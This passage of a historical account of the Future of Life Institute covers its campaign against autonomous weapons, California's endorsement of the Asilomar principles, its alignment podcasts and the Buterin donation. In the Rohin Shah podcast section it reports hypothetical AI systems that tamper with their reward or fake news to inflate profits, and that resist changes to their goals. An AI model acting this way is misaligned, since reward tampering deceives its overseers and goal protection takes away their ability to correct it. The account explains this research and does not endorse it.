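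The pledge went further than the earlier letters because the signatories made a promise about their own work as well as asking governments to act. However, FLI described no way to check whether they kept it, and a company that wanted to build such weapons could decline to sign.

The pledge gave FLI a larger part in the UN talks. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots invited it to speak at a side event in Geneva in August 2018, where Conn described scientists' support for a ban. Later that week she read a statement to the full meeting on behalf of FLI and the scientists who had signed its pledge and letters.

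The delegates were deciding whether to spend the following year negotiating a ban, working on a political declaration, or continuing their discussions. The *FLI August, 2018 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2018) reported that most countries wanted to move towards considering a ban, but the CCW acts only by consensus and a few countries blocked this. The meeting ended with more of the same discussions expected. Six months later, Tegmark wrote that the effort to limit these weapons had "collapsed".

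Conn also helped organize and moderate a two-day meeting in Pretoria, South Africa, that August. Twenty-nine delegates from 20 African countries discussed autonomous weapons and the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, and Conn gave a talk on nuclear winter. Two of the countries later signed the nuclear treaty. FLI gave no evidence that the meeting persuaded them, and other groups had been promoting the treaty for much longer.

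FLI also claimed some influence in Europe. In September 2018 the European Parliament passed a resolution supporting a ban on autonomous weapons. According to the *FLI December, 2018 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2019), the resolution incorporated Conn's comments at the UN. According to FLI's annual report, it only referred to the pledge and to FLI's earlier letters. By either account, politicians used material from the campaign. The resolution called for action but did not oblige any country to give up a weapon.

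The clearest change came at KAIST, a South Korean technical university that was preparing to set up a laboratory for AI weapons with a major arms company. In April 2018 Walsh organized a boycott of the university with FLI's help, and more than 50 researchers from 30 countries joined. Within a week KAIST promised not to do research "counter to human dignity", including on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The boycott probably worked because KAIST wanted the researchers' cooperation and they could withhold it. They had no comparable leverage over the governments in Geneva.

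The UN talks had not produced a treaty by the start of 2026. The CCW's members had given their expert group until a review conference in November 2026 to settle the elements of a possible agreement, still by consensus. On its policy pages, FLI now describes the CCW process as unsuccessful and notes that governments are looking for other places to negotiate.

### A policy guide for officials

Cussins Newman, FLI's AI policy specialist, had a master's degree in public policy from Harvard. In 2018 she attended a roundtable on AI governance in Dubai, spoke to a delegation of European policymakers about autonomous weapons, and took part in a working group on fairness and accountability at the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and nonprofits.

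She also compiled the AI policy page that FLI published that summer. It contained a survey of national and international AI strategies, a list of policy challenges with the main recommendations for dealing with them, and a list of further reading. Many governments were writing AI strategies at the time, and their officials could use the page to see what other countries had done.

The second part survives in revised form as *AI Policy Challenges* (Davey, 2018). Tucker Davey's name is on it, though FLI's 2018 newsletters credit the whole resource to Cussins Newman. It covers ten subjects, including jobs, health, manipulation, national security and AGI. The entry on surveillance explains that AI lets the authorities analyze video and other data in real time, and that some US police forces were already trying out predictive policing. It also cites the European Union's data protection regulation,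 with its requirements on data collection and its "right to explanation", and the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, which gives people more control over their personal information.

An official new to the subject would have learned from this entry what the problem was and which laws to read first. The entry does not compare the two laws or discuss what they cost to enforce, so it would have been little help in drafting a new one. The revised version also lacks the original's separate list of recommendations, which was the part most likely to be directly useful.

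A survey of government strategies compiled by hand also needs constant updating. When FLI rewrote the page as *Global AI Policy* (Yelizarova, 2022), it added a dashboard developed with the accounting firm PwC that used software to sort government documents by country, year and topic.

In 2018, the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research center, introduced Cussins Newman as both FLI's policy specialist and a research fellow at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley. Her reports *Toward AI Security* and *Decision Points in AI Governance* came out of the Berkeley research and are not FLI publications, although they cover similar subjects.

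### California's resolution on the Asilomar AI Principles

In April 2018, Kevin Kiley, a Republican member of the California State Assembly, introduced Assembly Concurrent Resolution 215 (ACR 215), which endorsed the Asilomar AI Principles. FLI said it had worked with Kiley to develop the resolution. He told Techwire, a government technology news service, that advances in AI would "shake the foundations of just about every policy area", and that the legislature had so far considered AI only in narrow ways.

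The resolution met no recorded opposition. LegiScan's *CA ACR215* lists 73 sponsors, most of them Democrats, and a Senate vote of 39 to 0 on 30 August. FLI said the whole legislature was unanimous, which is plausible, but LegiScan has no count of the Assembly floor vote.

In ACR 215, *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), the California Legislature "expresses its support" for the principles as "guiding values" for AI development and related policy. Most of the resolution recites the 23 principles, and its only instruction is for a clerk to send copies to Kiley. FLI's annual report called it a "new law", but the text does not support that description.

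A concurrent resolution can state the legislature's position, request action or settle the two houses' internal business. It does not have the force of law or go to the governor, according to Capitol Weekly's *Resolutions used in the California Legislature*. It therefore could not require an AI company to test a system, give a regulator new powers or set a fine. Capitol Weekly's example is a 2019 resolution recognizing Infrastructure Week.

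FLI knew this at the time. Its 2018 announcement, *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles*, acknowledged that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations". The error in the annual report may have been carelessness, perhaps encouraged by California's practice of filing adopted resolutions with a chapter number, as it does new laws.

Cussins Newman testified for FLI before a State Senate committee in Sacramento in August 2018. FLI did not name the committee or the measure, but Digital Democracy's *ACR 215* shows that the Senate Judiciary Committee discussed the resolution on 14 August, so she very probably testified at that hearing. She also spoke for FLI in the announcement, saying that the endorsement helped to establish "a framework of shared values" and urging other governments to follow. These sources do not show that she drafted the resolution or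 had the idea for it.

The resolution gave FLI a public endorsement from the state where many leading AI companies are based, and later legislators could cite it. In 2023 another Assembly member introduced a resolution that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called "virtually identical" to the earlier one. The committee considered the principles as relevant as ever, but the new resolution failed in the Senate.

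### Conn and Cussins Newman after FLI

Conn founded Mag10 Media, which helps organizations communicate about science, and continued to work on autonomous weapons. Doha Debates' *Ariel Conn* describes her as a specialist in the Pentagon's policy on these weapons and the UN talks about them.

Cussins Newman kept her connection with FLI for longer. In 2021, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, still gave FLI as her affiliation in a list of task force members (CNAS, 2021). She also became director of Berkeley's AI Security Initiative, which studies how AI affects global security. Nada Madkour now gives that title as her own (*Nada Madkour*), so Cussins Newman has probably left the position.

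In September 2025, Cussins Newman, still director but speaking for herself, supported SB 53, a California bill that has since become law. According to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, SB 53 requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties if they do not.

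## The podcasts and the end of the small team, 2018 to 2021

Conn had hosted a monthly FLI podcast since 2016, and in April 2018 Lucas Perry started another on value alignment. FLI counted 20 episodes and 83,000 listens across both series in 2018, nearly triple the year before. That was roughly 4,000 listens per episode, a tiny audience compared with the one FLI claimed for *Slaughterbots*, but Perry's episodes were long and often difficult.

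### Conn's podcast

Conn released an episode on the last business day of each month. According to the *FLI June, 2018 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2018), she covered all of FLI's subjects, including nuclear weapons, biotechnology and climate change. In June 2018, her guests discussed how to bring a wider range of people into the debate about AI, and how children relate to voice assistants such as Alexa.

In February 2018 she interviewed two colleagues, Meia Chita-Tegmark and Perry, about value alignment. She began with the statement "I believe that harming animals is bad". A vegetarian and a meat-eater can both sincerely agree with it because they mean different things by "harm". An AI system told to respect human values would have to decide whose meaning to use.

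Chita-Tegmark, a psychologist, thought the difficulty began with the individual. Some researchers hoped that AI could learn what people want from their behavior or feedback. She doubted that people could supply the right information, because they may be unaware of some of their preferences and have others that conflict. They also often fail to live up to their values. She wanted AI to help people become "what we should be, not just what we are".

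Perry wanted researchers in each field to identify the problems they could not solve without help from another field. On his own podcast, which began two months later, he put such problems to people from several fields.

Conn's last large podcast project was *Not Cool*, a series on the causes and effects of climate change and what to do about it. The Future of Life Institute released its 27 episodes between September and November 2019, about two a week. Conn stopped leading outreach that year.

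### The AI Alignment Podcast

Perry had studied philosophy at Boston College. Long Now Boston's *Lucas Perry* lists his other work at FLI, including grantmaking, a nuclear divestment campaign and "the conceptual landscape of the value alignment problem". The last item is further evidence that he contributed to FLI's value alignment map.

He wanted the series to treat alignment as a problem for many disciplines, so he interviewed philosophers and psychologists as well as computer scientists and governance specialists. He planned an episode a month but fell slightly behind. The Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018), released that December, was only the seventh episode.

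Most guests had an hour or more to explain their views. A later conversation with Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, lasted nearly two hours. FLI published transcripts, which made the arguments much easier to check than from a recording alone.

### William MacAskill on moral uncertainty

In September 2018 Perry asked William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of the effective altruism movement, how people should align AI when they are unsure what is right. In the Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill* (2018), MacAskill divided alignment into three problems. The first, the control problem, is getting a system to do what its user wants, such as cleaning a room without putting the cat in the bin. The second is combining the preferences of a whole society. The third, which he called "the actual alignment problem",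 is working out what people ought to do.

MacAskill worried that people would confuse what society wants with what is right. He pointed out that a few hundred years ago, what society wanted would have meant what white men wanted. A system that faithfully carried out their wishes could have protected slavery.

Even one person's behavior can be a poor guide to what is good for them. MacAskill imagined that he robbed a shop every morning to buy heroin. A friend who inferred his preferences from his actions would conclude that more heroin would be the best present for him. To do better, the friend would need some idea of what MacAskill would want if he were thinking clearly, and philosophers disagree about how to define that.

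MacAskill proposed postponing the moral question. He thought humanity should first reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing, then begin a "long reflection", perhaps lasting a million years, before deciding what to do with the future. AI systems could offer arguments, but people would keep the final judgment or hand it over only gradually. Although he was sympathetic to the idea that moral truths exist, he thought it would be reckless to tell a powerful AI to find out what is right and then do it.

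Perry doubted that the control problem was separate from the problem of human preferences. He argued that a robot could hardly clean a room safely without learning a good deal about what its owner cared about. MacAskill accepted that there was a large gray area. Perry also asked how likely the long reflection was, given the race to build AGI and the self-interest of governments. MacAskill thought it very unlikely. He cited the eradication of smallpox as proof that countries can cooperate on a large scale, but said such cases were rare.

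Given this answer, the long reflection is a weak plan, because it would work only if every powerful country and company agreed to wait. It is more useful as a reason to avoid decisions that later generations could not reverse. Perry's objections do not undermine the distinction between what people want and what is right, which matters even if nobody ever attempts a long reflection.

Perry also questioned whether moral truths exist. MacAskill thought people know directly that pain is bad, just as they know they are conscious. Perry suspected that the badness of pain might be an "evolutionary fiction", a feeling that helps animals survive but reveals no moral fact. MacAskill himself put the chance that nothing is good or bad at about 50%. But he argued that people could ignore that possibility when making decisions, because if nothing matters, no choice can be a mistake.

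### Peter Singer on moral facts

The following month, Perry raised the same doubt with Peter Singer, the moral philosopher best known for his work on animals and global poverty. The Future of Life Institute's *On Becoming a Moral Realist with Peter Singer* (2018) covers why Singer came to believe in moral facts after decades of denying them.

As a student, Singer learned from the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare that a moral judgment is a kind of command that the speaker must be willing to apply to everyone in a similar position. A slave owner who defends slavery must therefore accept that he could rightly be enslaved if the roles were reversed. Singer liked this because it forced people to consider everyone's interests. But Hare based the rule on the meaning of moral words, so a slave owner could escape it by refusing to use them. Singer wanted to be able to say that such a person was making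 a mistake.

Singer eventually found a stronger basis in the work of Derek Parfit and the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. Sidgwick had proposed a few moral axioms, including that one person's interests matter no more than the similar interests of another. Singer compared these axioms to mathematical truths, which people don't discover by experiment but find hard to deny when they think carefully about them.

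Perry replied that self-evidence seemed to be just a feeling, and that evolution could have produced the feeling whether or not the axiom was true. Singer agreed that evolution explains many moral reactions, such as the disgust people feel at incest even in imagined cases where the incest does no harm. But he thought equal concern for strangers was different, because it would seem to reduce a person's chances of surviving and having children. Thinkers in many cultures had still arrived at something like it, and he took this as evidence that they had found it by reason.

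This is a reasonable reply to the simplest evolutionary objection, but it leaves out other explanations. Large societies need rules that strangers can accept, and thinkers in several of them could have developed similar ideals for that reason. When Perry pressed him again on self-evidence, Singer said he might be mistaken and had no further argument to offer.

In remarks recorded after the interview, Perry said that if Singer is right, a system trained on human behavior would learn only the moral opinions of imperfectly rational people, while a fully rational AGI might discover moral truths for itself. He asked how people could ever know whether to trust such an AGI.

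Singer had already imagined rational aliens who understood why human interests should count but liked the taste of human flesh so much that they ate people anyway. An AI system could likewise understand morality perfectly and not care, so even if Singer is right about moral facts, engineers would still have to make the system act on them.

### Rohin Shah's guide to the research groups

Perry's interviews with Rohin Shah addressed the more practical problem that few people could follow what all the research groups were doing. Shah, a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), summarized new research in a weekly newsletter. He had given a talk on the subject at FLI's 2019 conference in Puerto Rico, and Perry invited him to expand on it. Metacast's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 1)* (2019) dates the first part to 11 April and gives its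 length as an hour and 17 minutes.

In the Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 1)*, Shah warned that his descriptions of other groups would probably be "somewhat wrong". He associated CHAI mainly with finding out what people want and getting AI to pursue it. Some DeepMind researchers worked on similar questions, while FLI co-founder Viktoriya Krakovna, also at DeepMind, studied how to keep a system from causing harmful side effects. He understood her aim as preventing catastrophe, which does not require a system to know everything its users want.

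MIRI had a very different approach. Its researchers thought that people would have to get the design of a far more intelligent system almost exactly right to remain in control of it. They believed experiments on weaker systems could not provide enough confidence, so they wanted a theory of intelligence that would support guarantees close to mathematical proof. Part of this work concerned "embedded agency", the study of agents that are part of the world they act on and so can change themselves.

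Perry asked why this was a problem when engineers decide what information an AI system receives and what it can do. Shah agreed that it was not much of a problem for the systems of the time. He described a future system that reads the news and trades shares to increase the number in a bank account. If it understood its situation well enough, it might change the number directly or create fake news that made its reward function register huge profits. Its designers would have assumed the news was real, but the system's actions would have made that assumption false.

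They then discussed whether a system would protect its goals. Shah explained that an agent told only to fetch coffee would resist a change that made it want tea, because it would then fetch no coffee. Perry objected that people learn more about their values over time and need to be able to correct the system. Shah agreed that this was a different way of approaching the problem. Mallah's 2017 map did not include this conflict between a system protecting its goals and people needing to correct it.

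The episode gives a clear account of why the groups disagreed. Shah said that most current methods for learning human goals were unlikely to work on superintelligent AI and that nobody claimed they would. He also admitted that his explanation of how MIRI might use its theory sounded "kind of dumb", because the theory did not exist yet.

Perry released a second part soon afterwards and invited Shah back a year later with another researcher, Buck Shlegeris, for *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*. Together the episodes are a useful record of how researchers' views changed.

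### Who listened

There is little evidence of who used the series. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Featured on AI Alignment Podcast* (2018) recommended Shah's first interview but credited the podcast to the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Perry's *The metaethics of joy, suffering, and artificial intelligence* (2018), an episode with Brian Tomasik and David Pearce, has an entry in an online bibliography. The Future of Life Institute displays enthusiastic listener reviews on its podcast page, but it chose them itself. Perry ran a listener survey in 2019, which at least suggests he wanted criticism.

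Published criticism of the podcast is hard to find, but the transcripts show two weaknesses. Perry's early choice of philosophers was narrow. Pearce, MacAskill and Singer all treated pleasure and suffering as central to ethics, and Perry shared some of their sympathies. When Singer said that rational aliens would not necessarily be hedonistic consequentialists, who judge actions by how much happiness they produce, Perry answered, "I think they should be." Listeners heard much less from people who base ethics on rights, duties or religion. Perry later broadened the discussion of moral facts by interviewing the philosopher Peter Railton, whose views Singer had argued against.

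The series was also hard for beginners. Perry often used several technical terms in one question, and he skipped the basics of MacAskill's theory because MacAskill had explained them on another podcast. This probably suited researchers and students, but it made the series less useful to the wider public that Conn was trying to reach.

The AI Alignment Podcast ended as a separate series in 2020, after 29 episodes. Perry continued to interview alignment researchers on the main FLI podcast, and was hosting it in November 2021 when Shah made his fourth appearance. It is unclear exactly when Perry left FLI or what he did next. Gus Docker now hosts and directs the podcast.

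### The Buterin donation

In 2020, just before FLI became rich, its spending fell to its lowest level since 2014 and was less than a sixth of what it had been in 2018. If FLI received all of Open Philanthropy's $176,000 grant that year, the grant supplied more than a third of its revenue. The figures below come from the tax returns collected by ProPublica.

| Year | Contributions | Gain or loss on assets sold | Total revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
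|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $481,825 | $0 | $482,479 | $468,809 | $2,360,211 |
| 2021 | $670,530,459 | −$123,558,439 | $549,531,672 | $16,065,773 | $537,063,467 |
| 2022 | $21,898 | −$90,006,069 | −$85,626,657 | $379,048,482 | $11,577,504 |

Almost all of FLI's money in 2021 came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Politico reported the gift in *The little-known AI group that got $660 million* (Bordelon, 2024), which described FLI as a young nonprofit with a "war chest" and about two dozen employees.

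Buterin gave FLI Shiba Inu coins, a cryptocurrency that had begun as a joke. According to Fortune (2021), the currency's anonymous creator claimed to have given Buterin half of all the coins in August 2020, trusting him not to sell them. Buterin started giving them away in May 2021. After he donated a tenth of the available coins to a COVID-19 relief fund in India, the price fell by a third.

The coins' unstable price probably explains why FLI's revenue was much lower than its contributions. A nonprofit records donated coins at their value when it receives them, and reports a loss if it sells them for less. Over two years, FLI reported losses of $214 million on asset sales, nearly a third of the contributions it recorded in 2021.

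FLI almost certainly passed most of the remainder on to other organizations. Its expenses in 2022 were $379 million, of which only about $2 million went to pay, and it ended that year with less than $12 million. FLI later named a fellowship program in technical AI safety after Buterin.

### The new staff

FLI's payroll was still small just after the donation. ProPublica lists two paid officers and key employees for 2021. Jared Brown, the director of US and international policy, received $124,136, and Anthony Aguirre, a founder, received $62,118. FLI's total for salaries that year leaves only about $5,000 for everyone else. Perry was hosting the podcast at the time, so unless he was unpaid, FLI must have paid him some other way, perhaps as a contractor.

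By then the core team had largely broken up. Perry and Mallah were still at FLI, and Jessica Cussins Newman was still affiliated with it while working at Berkeley. Conn had left, and it is unclear when Tucker Davey and David Stanley left.

In 2022 FLI filled several senior jobs that the small team had shared or done without. Aguirre became executive director, Mark Brakel directed policy, and Blake Pierson ran communications, outreach and operations. FLI paid Max Tegmark $466,421 as president that year, after paying him nothing in 2021.

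The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* divides the work into policy, communications, grantmaking and a "futures" program, which uses storytelling and forecasting to explore how technology could turn out well. In 2018, policy had been mainly Cussins Newman's job. FLI's *Our people* now lists 40 staff. More than half of them work in policy, and Mallah is the only one left from the core team.
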